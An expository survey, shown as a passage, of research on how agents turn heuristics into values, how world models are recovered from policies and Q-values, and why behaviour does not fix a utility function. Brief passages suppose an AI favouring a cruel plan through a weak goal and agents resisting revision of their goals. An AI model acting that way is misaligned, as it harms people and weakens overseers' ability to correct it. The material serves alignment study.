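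Ruthenis stresses that after a conjunction, the agent stops caring about the original goals. If circumstances change so that four and six no longer add up to a lively lesson, the teacher should give up the four and the six and pursue the ten in some other way. This means she can still teach well on a video call, where there are no rows. But ten answers from one eager pupil would completely satisfy the new goal, even though they would include none of the back-row answers her old habit aimed for.

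Ruthenis gives two examples of his own. In the first, a deontologist, who judges actions by rules, instinctively shies away from murder. She might decide that she is averse to it because she dislikes people dying. She would then try to minimise deaths, even by doing things she wasn't willing to do before, such as killing a serial killer herself. In the second, a vain man who grew up rich acquired a taste for expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he values objects that signal high status. He still loves his cars and pillows, but he would happily swap them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

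Whether these people have discovered their values or lost some of them depends on whether the original values were only ever means. In a later comment on *Value systematization*, a post about how values become coherent, Ruthenis wrote that he had moved away from the idea that training instils a powerful drive to compile values. His simpler explanation was that agents who reason on a larger scale translate their values into the concepts they use on that scale. For example, someone who likes Bob and Alice may find it convenient to think in terms of liking people. An ideal agent would use this translation as a shortcut and never forget that it originally cared about Bob and Alice, but people do forget, so their values drift towards the general version.

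On this later account, the vain man should keep his cars unless he only ever wanted them as signs of status. The rule that an agent drops its original goals would then describe a common human failing, not what a careful agent does. A reply to the comment defended the change from specific to general values by arguing that specific values are often too vague to preserve. For example, a rule against lying does not settle what counts as a lie, but a more general value can. That may justify revising the rule, but it does not show that the agent should stop caring about everything the rule protected.

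Many pairs of goals have nothing in common downstream. Ruthenis's example is a person's taste in fruit and her views on the Oxford comma, though he speculates that enjoying ambiguity might lead her to like both bittersweet fruit and sentences without the comma. If the planner finds no such link, it uses disjunction. It keeps both goals as separate terms and can connect them later if its world model grows to include a link. The commenter asks what the model implies for an agent with one heuristic for diamonds and another for ice cream. Ruthenis answers that these goals can't merge, so the agent would work out what trade-offs it is willing to make and maximise a weighted sum of the two. The sum might have limits. If the ice cream heuristic never gets stronger after a thousand ice creams, the agent may treat a thousand as enough. The compiled utility function can therefore have several terms,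 as long as it has some way of trading them off.

### Trading goals off

Separate terms conflict when the agent can't satisfy all of them. Ruthenis proposes that the planner reuse the activation strengths by looking for the plan with the lowest expected sum of strengths. He admits that he did not find a compact general description of how conflicts get resolved, which is an important gap.

The camper has to decide where to pitch her tent. Let x be the distance from the tent to a stream, in tens of metres. One goal is to have water at hand, with target x = 0 and weight 3. Another is to be able to hear footsteps over the water, with target x = 10 and weight 1. If activation strength grows in proportion to distance from the target, the total is

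3|x| + |x − 10|

Every step towards the stream lowers the first term three times as fast as it raises the second, so the minimum is at x = 0. She sleeps on the bank and hears nothing. If strength grows with the square of the distance, the total is

3x² + (x − 10)²

Its slope is 6x + 2(x − 10), which is zero at x = 2.5, so she sleeps 25 metres from the stream.

The targets and weights have not changed. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1.5 puts the minimum at x = 1, and changing it to 3 puts the minimum at about 3.7. As the exponent grows, the minimum approaches 5, halfway between the targets.

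The camper's past choices may not show which curve is right. If every forest she has visited offered only a site on the bank and a site 100 metres away, she would have chosen the bank on either curve:

| Site | Total, strength proportional to distance | Total, strength proportional to squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 10 | 100 |
| x = 2.5 | 15 | 75 |
| x = 10 | 30 | 300 |

The curves disagree only when a site in between becomes available. A planner that searches widely will find such sites, so its choices will soon depend on a detail that her habits never had to determine. She could imagine the third site and notice what she felt, but that relies on her heuristics responding to an imagined compromise as they would to a real one.

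Summing the strengths may also change what she does in places she knows well. Suppose that her strengths grow in proportion to distance and that, before she had a planner, the stronger heuristic always prevailed. Closer than 25 metres, the wish to hear footsteps was stronger and moved her away from the stream. Further out, the wish for water was stronger and moved her back. She therefore settled at 25 metres, where both strengths were 7.5. If she now compiles her values by adding the same strengths, the best site is the bank, because the sum depends on how fast each strength changes with distance and not on where the two are equal. To reproduce her old behaviour from these strengths, the planner would have to minimise squared distances. Working that out requires also recovering the rule that settled conflicts, which *Value Formation* leaves open.

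The commenter finds the resulting goal of minimising total activation bizarre, and traces it to the assumption that strength increases with distance from a target. The commenter thinks this may hold as a tendency but sees no reason for it to hold strictly. Ruthenis replies that his analysis doesn't depend on the assumption and only needs heuristics to favour some states of the world model over others. That is enough to rank outcomes for each goal, but not to settle a compromise between goals. The wish for water ranks the three sites by closeness to the stream, and the wish for quiet ranks them in reverse, whichever curve relates strength to distance. The planner also needs a measure of how much worse each site is for each goal, which the assumption about activation strength was supposed to provide.

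Adding strengths also means that a weak goal can determine the AI's choice when a stronger goal doesn't distinguish between the options. The commenter had asked why an AI with a heuristic for valuing humans would ever support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis answers with a case he admits is unrealistic, in which an AI cares strongly about people but not about torn-off thumbs, and also has a much weaker taste for cruelty. A plan to tear off someone's thumb scores zero on the strong goal, whatever that goal's weight, and above zero on the weak one, so the AI favours the plan.

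### The order of compiling

The planner doesn't recover all its goals at once, and the order can affect the result. Ruthenis imagines someone with three equally strong goals. She likes looking at spiders, she likes learning about their biology, and she wants to flee when one is near her. She lives somewhere with few spiders, so she spends her days looking at pictures and reading facts online, and rarely feels the urge to flee. She compiles the first two goals into "I like spiders". Then she moves to a country full of spiders and is shocked to find that she is afraid of them.

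She might now settle on liking spiders from a distance. Or she might suppress her fear entirely, because it conflicts with an established value whenever it appears. If she had grown up among spiders, all three goals would have had the same chance to operate, and she might have concluded that spiders are kind of neat but freak her out.

The conjunction explains the difference better than addition alone, since two strengths of 1 outweigh a third in whatever order she adds them. Looking at pictures and reading about biology never conflicted with fleeing from real spiders, but the general goal "I like spiders" does, because it also covers spiders in her bedroom. She formed that goal before she had met the cases that would have stopped her from generalising.

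Ruthenis's remedy is decompilation, in which the agent splits a compiled goal back into the goals it came from and tries to combine them differently. His example is a smoker who also wants to be healthy. If the desire for health is always stronger, the desire to smoke drops out when the two are combined. But perhaps the desire to smoke was itself compiled from wanting to relax when stressed and wanting to feel cool. The smoker can then recombine those two goals into carrying a stylish fidget toy, which doesn't harm his lungs. An agent can also decompile a goal when it discovers that something it valued doesn't exist.

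Decompiling works only while the original goals still exist, and Ruthenis thinks they may not last in people. Once the vain man has pursued status for a while, he develops new habits around it. These earn the rewards that used to reinforce his fondness for cars and pillows, so the old habits may die out. If they do, he has nothing to return to, even if he suspects he compiled his values badly.

By contrast, a trained AI system whose weights no longer change would keep its original heuristics as training left them, and its compiled goals would only be conclusions it had reached while running. If it found a mistake, it could discard those conclusions and start again. Ruthenis suggests that such a system might end up with the same values whatever order it worked in, so that one could in principle derive them from its parameters and its world model without knowing what it had read since training.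 But the system would also have to notice its mistakes, and starting again wouldn't settle a conflict whose answer depends on an unknown curve. Even a perfect compilation would recover only the goals behind the heuristics, and those goals might differ from the reward that shaped the heuristics.

### Heuristics that interfere

Some heuristics act on thoughts, and these can affect the compiling itself. Ruthenis mentions a spiritual person who refuses to consider a picture of the world without spirits, and someone who rejects any line of thought that implies she must hate her friends. An agent may also have a heuristic that stops the compiling at a certain point, even though some inconsistency remains. Ruthenis thinks this is how people remain deontologists. The woman who shied away from murder might refuse to ask what her aversion is for, because she can tell what she would conclude.

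A goal's influence on the final utility function depends partly on its activation strength and partly on whether the heuristic behind it can interfere with the agent's thinking. A heuristic that can block a conclusion has an advantage regardless of how much the agent would otherwise care about its goal. A habit of folding blankets, which Ruthenis counts as a very weak value, cannot block conclusions, so it lacks this advantage.

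Another commenter goes further, arguing that each time the agent uses its planner to pursue a recovered goal, that run of the planner has a reason to prevent any compiling that might discard the goal. Ruthenis replies that most runs of the planner are not like agents with interests to protect. A person escaping from certain death, for example, plans a way out without considering whether moral philosophy will someday weaken her desire to live. He adds that training might establish the tendency to compile before the agent is clever enough to resist it. But he agrees that some people do resist, either because they distrust abstract arguments about the greater good or because they prefer not to be coherent. How far the compiling goes would then depend on how strong the tendency is compared with the heuristics that oppose it.

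The planner can also go wrong without any interference. It never has direct access to a heuristic's purpose, so it can't confirm that it inferred the right goal. Working through thousands of habits is also slow, so the planner may take a shortcut and adopt a ready-made account of the meaning of life from a religion or philosophy. Ruthenis compares this to multiplying twenty-digit numbers with a calculator nobody has checked instead of by hand. He concludes that the final result may have little to do with the agent's original heuristics. A person who adopted utilitarianism from a book and a person who derived it from her own aversions might describe their values identically.

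An outsider could try to do the compiling instead, since the agent's heuristics couldn't obstruct it there. Ruthenis sketches this for the bacterium *E. coli*, which has no planner and can't examine itself. A researcher would draw a causal graph of the bacterium's surroundings, scan the bacterium for mechanisms that detect some feature and respond to it, infer a goal for each mechanism, and combine the goals. Ruthenis isn't sure how meaningful it is to speak of a bacterium's values. The researcher would still have to choose an order in which to combine the goals and a rule for conflicts, and would need an accurate model of the world and access to the heuristics. An observer who can only watch an agent's behavior starts without that model or that access.

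## Recovering a world model from a policy or from value estimates

A researcher who infers a bacterium's goals by observing it has to supply her own model of its surroundings. With some agents, she could infer that model from their behaviour if she already knew their goals.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) describes three inferences that relate a policy, a goal and a world model, each taking two of them as known and looking for the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, though several goals often fit. The paper's own result derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

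"World model" here means an approximation of the transition function. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that other researchers use the term more loosely, for anything from learned simulators to video generators. A network that only represented the positions of pieces on a game board would not have a world model in the narrower sense, because it would not predict the result of a move.

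### Either-or goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that can be given many different goals. Such an agent chooses each action based on its history and its goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to some maximum depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

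Suppose the floor of the cleaning robot's corridor is slippery, so that when the robot tries to move left from room 4, it reaches room 3 with a probability of 0.7. A researcher who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot a goal with two options. The robot can either move left first and then succeed in at most *k* of ten attempts at the slippery move, or move right first and then succeed in more than *k* of ten. It has to go back to room 4 before each attempt, and it can't influence how the attempts turn out. It can only choose which option to bet on, and the researcher can tell which one it chose from its first move.

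| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Robot's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The researcher raises *k* until the robot switches. It switches at 7 out of 10, so she estimates the probability at about 0.7. She needs only the first move for each goal, so she doesn't have to watch any attempts. If the robot's failure rate were 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8 and still be good enough, so her estimate would be rougher.

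Richens and colleagues prove that for a goal depth of *n* the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, since each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first move uses one. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. Depth can also make up for incompetence. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that accepts goals of depth 501 reveals as much as the perfect agent at depth 51.

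The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 51, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.01 can be off by 0.02, so it could be zero or three times the true value. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions at that depth without knowing whether the event ever happens.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are consistent. But the environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also observe the state completely and choose its actions without randomness. A classroom breaks most of these conditions. For example, a teacher can't return a pupil to the state she was in before an embarrassing question.

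Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows much less than it is often taken to show, which is that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They say it shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state. Their own theorem excludes such agents, because an agent that ignored its goals would fail at many of them.

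### Agents with only immediate goals

The either-or goals work because they make the agent compare success with failure over several attempts at one action. Suppose the robot accepts only goals about where it will be after its next move. If it moves left when told to get to room 3, then moving left is at least as likely to get it there as moving right, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.002 and 0.001.

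Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals doesn't narrow the possible range of any transition probability. The agent's choices would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effects, and in that world the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Many heuristics may resemble this agent. The schoolteacher's habit of asking an easy question gets its result within seconds, so it could work perfectly without containing any information about what happens to the pupil later in the term.

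### Testing the recovery

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 for goals of depth 10 and fell only to 0.155 for deeper goals. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031. Deeper goals therefore helped mainly when the agent had learned more about the environment.

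Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on the failure rate. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model as long as the agent did well on average. Each agent contained a learned model and planned with it. The recovery algorithm had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices. It didn't test whether an agent trained without a model forms one.

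### Agents that randomise or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows an agent to randomise, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that knows nothing can always do at least half as well as the best agent by tossing a coin between the two options. The guarantee is also looser. With 25 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, the error can reach about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

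The second extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, even an agent to which every state looks identical. Such an agent never knows where it is, but the test goals have no time limit, so it can wander at random until it happens to make the required attempts. It only has to get the opening bet right. Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent could achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

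This limits how useful the extension is for people. A teacher usually has to judge from faces and voices whether a pupil has understood. If her goals are about those faces and voices, her success doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover how understanding itself develops.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The researcher can offer the robot a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the robot would rather bet on three successes in a row (34 per cent) than on one failure (30 per cent), but would rather bet on one failure than on four successes in a row (24 per cent). If the robot is optimal, these two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.73. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment.

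### From value estimates to a model

Many reinforcement learning programs store Q-values (estimates of future reward), which an observer who can see inside the agent can use in addition to its choices. Programs that learn Q-values without learning to predict the next state are called model-free. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Q-values for several goals can still determine the transition function.

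The Q-value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to. Each possible next state has a worth for a given goal, which consists of the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of carrying on from there. Weighting these worths by the probabilities of the next states gives the Q-value. If M is a table of worths with a row for each goal and a column for each next state, P is the list of probabilities for one action, and Q is the list of that action's Q-values, then

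MP = Q

Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of P to find Q. Given M and Q, one can try to solve for P instead.

Suppose a delivery robot presses a button in a lift that can open on floor 1, floor 3 or floor 2. For the goal of delivering to floor 1, the three floors are worth 1, 0 and 0.5. For the goal of delivering to floor 3, they are worth 0, 1 and 0.5. The robot's Q-value for pressing the button is 0.5 for both goals:

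M = (1, 0, 0.5; 0, 1, 0.5), Q = (0.5, 0.5)

Perhaps the lift goes to floor 1 half the time and floor 3 the other half, so that P = (0.5, 0.5, 0). But P = (0, 0, 1), where the lift always stops at floor 2, would fit just as well. Both lifts give the same two Q-values, so measuring those values more precisely would not distinguish them. A third goal, worth 1 on floor 2 and 0 elsewhere, adds the row (0, 0, 1). Its Q-value is 0 for the first lift and 1 for the second.

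Letcher and colleagues call their method P-learning. It starts with a guess at P, works out which Q-values the guess implies, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference from the agent's Q-values. In the simplest version each step is

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where α sets the size of the step. When the goals determine P uniquely, the method reaches the same answer from any starting guess. Otherwise the answer depends partly on the guess. With only the first two goals in the lift example, someone who began by assuming that all three floors were equally likely would stay there, because that guess also implies Q-values of 0.5 and 0.5. The result would look like a discovery about the agent, but it would just be the researcher's initial assumption.

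The number of goals needed depends mostly on how random the environment is:

| Environment | Goals that are enough to determine P |
|---|---|
| Finite, no randomness | One, for almost every possible reward function |
| Finite, each action has at most N possible results | N − 1 suitable goals if the researcher knows which results are possible, otherwise 2N − 1 |
| Finite, any amount of randomness | As many suitable goals as there are states |
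| Continuous with *d* dimensions, no randomness | 2*d* + 1 with bell-shaped rewards and a very smooth value function; with all-or-nothing rewards, enough goals to cover the space |
| Continuous, with randomness | A whole region of goals, proved only for agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal |

These figures assume exact Q-values. When transitions are deterministic, small errors often don't matter, because the researcher only has to find the next state whose values most closely match the action's Q-values. When transitions are random, errors in the Q-values cause errors in the recovered probabilities, and these can be larger the closer the goals are to duplicating each other.

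### Experiments with P-learning

Letcher and colleagues first used FourRooms, in which an agent moves around a grid of connected rooms. One goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when moves always worked, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. Agents were trained on four targets and rewarded only for the position of the fingertip. Their Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. The model was also accurate about the arm's velocity, although no reward depended on it. P-learning fits a model that makes the Q-values consistent with one another, so perhaps the values of neighbouring states were wrong in similar ways and the errors mostly cancelled out. Agents that performed better also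 had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's reward and its model's error across networks of different sizes.

The researchers then trained new policies for three tasks entirely inside the recovered model: reaching a point twice as far away as any training target, putting the joints at particular angles, and reaching a particular velocity. The policies were close to optimal on all three when tested in the real simulation.

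They got similar results in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The model recovered from an agent trained on four goals about the car's position was good enough to plan for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. They also trained an agent on four goals about velocity, and the two agents' models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. It is encouraging that agents with different goals seem to have learned much the same thing about the world. But the models also shared most of their errors, so agreement between the two agents would not have shown that either was right.

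P-learning works only if the researcher has the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function for each goal. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large environments, and their theory does not cover agents that observe only part of their surroundings or that don't learn Q-values.

### When two futures have the same value

An earlier paper seems to contradict these results. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an agent's action by describing the future it expected. They gave a short proof that one cannot in general recover that expected future from an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning.

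In one example, an agent chooses between an upper path and a lower path. Each path leads to a second choice, where the better option gives a reward of 2. Both first actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, and someone who sees only this value can't tell which path the agent has in mind.

This example has only one reward function, and the upper and lower states tie in value, so their columns in M are identical. The equation MP = Q therefore can't distinguish an action that leads to the upper state from one that leads to the lower state. The guarantee for environments without randomness requires every column of M to be different. If the best payoff on the upper path were 2.1, the Q-values would be 2.1 and 2, and P-learning could match each action to its destination.

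Ties are rare among all possible reward functions but common among those people actually write. Letcher and colleagues' own first example is a maze with a single goal, where the value of a position depends only on its distance from the goal, so all positions at the same distance tie. They suggest adding a little random noise to the reward during training, which breaks the ties but does not help with an agent that has already been trained.

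Yau and colleagues also wanted to know which of the two paths the agent intended to take. Even a complete transition function would not reveal this, because the paths are equally good. P-learning takes the policy as an input, so it does not need to infer the intended path.

One solution is to record the missing information during training. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates a "belief map" of the states it expects to visit. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives back the Q-value, at least when the agent stores its values in a table. In blackjack, the map showed that one badly trained agent stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going bust. People usually have no such record of what they expected while forming their habits.

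### Whether the agent can use the model

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The Reacher experiment illustrates the difference. The agent's Q-values contained enough information to reach a chosen velocity, but the agent had no way to aim for one, so the researchers had to extract the model and run a planner on it. Until then, the model was implicit in the sense used here, because no planner could read it.

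Ruthenis claims that much of what an agent knows is in its heuristics and not in its world model. P-learning shows that such knowledge can exist and can be turned into a form that a planner can use. But P-learning is an outside algorithm with access to the full table of Q-values and the rewards, and it isn't clear that an agent could do the same for itself. A planner that could detect only how strongly each heuristic was activated would have far less information.

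The recovered model may also fall short of what Ruthenis's planner requires. He describes the world model as a causal graph, but Richens and colleagues point out that a transition function doesn't settle which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose a pupil always lowers her eyes when she is silent. Her teacher could predict both without knowing which causes the other, and could pursue any goal in that classroom. If lessons move online, the connection might break, and then the direction of causation matters. The ability to pursue new goals doesn't require learning causal relationships, but earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt found that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned them.

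Someone's beliefs may matter more than the truth when reconstructing her reasons. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the agent's actual chance of success with the chance according to its own world model. Asking the same questions then reveals what the agent believes, including its mistakes. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts more or less consistently with it.

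### An agent with one set of values

These methods all work best on an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given, which a person or an animal with its own values won't do. The schoolteacher would refuse a goal that required her to embarrass the same pupil ten times, however well she could predict the result.

A researcher could instead ask the teacher to bet, for a cash prize, on how many of the next ten quiet pupils will answer an easy question. Her bets would work much like the either-or goals, as long as she cared about the prize and had no other stake in the outcome. But she would probably answer from her explicit picture of her pupils. A quiet pupil at the back of the room triggers her habit of asking easy questions, but a bet doesn't, so any knowledge contained only in the habit might never affect her answers. The bets would best reveal the knowledge that her planner can already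 use.

With P-learning, a single set of values can be enough to recover the world model, but only if nothing in the environment is random and different outcomes have different values. In random environments it generally isn't enough. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four upwards, there are environments that no single reward function can identify, even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor (how much the agent cares about later rewards).

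Her heuristics can't supply those goals on their own, even if she has many of them and their activation strengths behave like Q-values. Each heuristic tends to bring about a different state of the world, but P-learning requires the reward for each goal, and the purposes of the heuristics are what the researcher is trying to find. A researcher who guessed the purposes and the world model together could make many combinations fit. For example, the teacher might ask a quiet pupil an easy question because she believes quiet pupils enjoy it and wants them to be happy, or because she believes most of them dread it but that any answer will end the silence, and she wants the silence to end.

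## Why behaviour alone does not determine the utility function

Suppose a researcher knows how the schoolteacher's classroom works and what the teacher expects to follow from anything she might do, but doesn't know the teacher's goals. The researcher can then look for goals that would make her choices sensible. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and looks for the reward. "Reward" here means the numbers that the agent's choices are assumed to maximise, whether or not it was trained on them.

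### Rewards that fit the same choices

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method for inferring a reward from behaviour in 2000. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as looking for a reward under which the expert's action in each state has a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every action then has a Q-value of zero. Ng and Russell therefore picked, from the rewards that pass, one that makes the expert's actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. But the preference for wide margins comes from the algorithm, and an expert who barely cared which action she took could have behaved in the same way.

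Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, also leaves the best policy unchanged. This is harmless while the agent has one goal, since its ranking of outcomes stays the same, but it matters once a planner adds several goals together. When both strengths grew in proportion to distance, the camper who cared about water with weight 3 and about hearing footsteps with weight 1 slept on the bank. Multiplying the second goal by 4 doesn't change how that goal ranks outcomes, but it moves her tent 100 metres from the stream.

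A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the corridor robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for every move that leaves it in room 3, where the charger is. Let Φ be 10 in room 5 and 0 elsewhere. Under the new reward, entering room 5 earns 9, leaving it costs 10, and staying there costs 1 per move. Someone reading this list might conclude that the robot's main aim is to get into room 5. But leaving one move later costs 0.9 × 10 = 9 in discounted terms, which cancels the gain. Staying for ever costs 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which also comes to 9. The robot should still go to the charger, and no record of its moves could show which of the two rewards it has.

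Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on how someone will use the reward, which Joar Skalse and colleagues studied for inverse reinforcement learning in 2023. Suppose the researcher stores the shaped reward as a number for each room and action, so that "move right in room 4" earns 9, and somebody then locks the door between rooms 4 and 5. A planner given this reward would make the robot push against the door forever, earning 9 a move without the deduction of 10 for leaving. If the researcher had instead based the reward on the rooms the robot actually leaves and enters, pushing the door would earn nothing and the planner would send the robot to the charger.

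Changing the discount factor also breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor of 0.5, entering room 5 and staying there is worth 9 − 1 = 8, while staying with the charger is worth 2. A planner this impatient would leave the charger for room 5. Two rewards that fit the robot's behaviour equally well can therefore lead to opposite plans, even if the corridor never changes.

Ambiguity can also arise without such arithmetic, when different goals produce the same behaviour, as the teacher's possible goals always did in her old classroom. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. Moving the lessons online adds one such environment. Their own result concerns agents that are not optimal, for which more environments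 may not help.

### Rationality as a second unknown

Researchers often allow for human mistakes by assuming "noisy rationality", meaning that a person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes slips at random. But many mistakes aren't random. Suppose a teacher means to return to every quiet pupil but always forgets those who arrived late. A method that assumes random slips would treat each lapse as evidence that she doesn't care about latecomers, and would assign that false conclusion a higher probability after every lesson.

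The researcher therefore has to infer both the teacher's reward, R, and the reward-to-policy map, *p*, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy is π = p(R). Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some map produces that policy from that reward. Their one-line proof uses the map that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

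Their other examples are more troubling. For any map *p*, define its negative as the map that treats each reward as if it were the opposite one:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If a competent agent with reward R fits the behaviour, an agent that wants the exact opposite and reliably works against itself fits too. Applied to the teacher, four of the readings that fit look like this:

| What she values | How this produces her actions | What a planner with those values would do |
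|---|---|---|
| Pupils joining in | Fairly competently, with some biases | Look for better ways to draw them in |
| Pupils staying silent | She reliably does what defeats her aim | Keep the class silent |
| Doing exactly what she does | She takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | Repeat her habits, including her mistakes |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she valued | Anything at all |

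An assistant that wanted to help her couldn't safely hedge between the readings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the assistant adopts, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. If the worst possible mistake loses 10 points, every policy risks losing at least 5.

### Why simplicity does not help

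The obvious reply is that the second reading is absurd and a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the map and the reward.

The program for the indifferent reading can generate the teacher's policy from the sensible explanation, "she wants pupils to join in", instead of listing everything she would do in every situation. It applies the map to that reward, and an extra instruction tells it to output the resulting policy whatever reward it is given. If the sensible explanation takes a million bits and the extra instruction takes 50, the indifferent reading takes at most 1,000,050, and it may take far fewer if there is a shorter way to generate the policy. Inserting two minus signs into the sensible explanation takes about as few bits as the extra instruction,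 so the reading on which the teacher wants silence is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of someone's biases would also depend on who wrote it, since American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people's views of their own values shift with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is informal, because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible explanation, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

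Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The results hold for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible explanation would be assuming the conclusion.

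The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it has never met. When Ruthenis's camper tests her alarm on imagined forests, she learns more of her own policy. This can improve her predictions of herself. If she assumes she is reasonably competent, it can also separate goals that always coincided in the past, but it can't justify that assumption. Even if she imagined every possible forest, she would know only her full policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann show is not enough to determine her utility function.

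People nevertheless regularly attribute goals to each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like and which goals are likely, and that these assumptions go beyond anything learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough, with ordinary data supplying the rest.

### Looking inside the agent

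The theorem concerns what can be inferred from an agent's policy, so it doesn't cover evidence from inspecting the agent's internals. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent's policy from white-box knowledge of its internal modules. It also describes structured white-box knowledge, where the observer knows what the modules mean and can label them as, for example, "beliefs" or "preferences".

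White-box access would greatly help an engineer work out whether the corridor robot has a goal. If she found a planner that reads its goal from the memory cell, the theory that the robot has no goal would become much less plausible.

A utility function with its sign reversed is hard to rule out. A programmer can send a robot to its charger by scoring each room by its closeness to the charger and having the planner pick the highest score, or by scoring each room by its distance and having the planner pick the lowest. Programmers do both, and usually call the distance a cost. If she called it a reward instead, the same code would describe a robot that loves being far from its charger and always makes the worst available move. Inspecting the code further would not refute this description. People would reject it because of what they think it means to want something.

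The labels may also not correspond to any distinct part of the agent. A commenter on the post asks what happens if no module corresponds to preferences, and onlookers instead calculate "preferences" from many parts of the agent. This seems likely for an agent made largely of heuristics. The teacher's habit might consist of a sensitivity to silence, a set of questions and a slight tension that eases when somebody speaks, none of which is the goal of having pupils join in.

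She can notice when the tension eases, which an observer who sees only her actions can't, and use this as evidence of what the habit is for. But she has to assume that relief is a sign of what she values. A smoker feels relief when he lights a cigarette, and may insist that the relief comes from his addiction, not his values. Access to internal structure therefore gets around the theorem only with an assumption about which internal states count as values. That is probably easier to defend than a complete theory of someone's biases, but it's still a normative assumption.

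### Skills, biases and values

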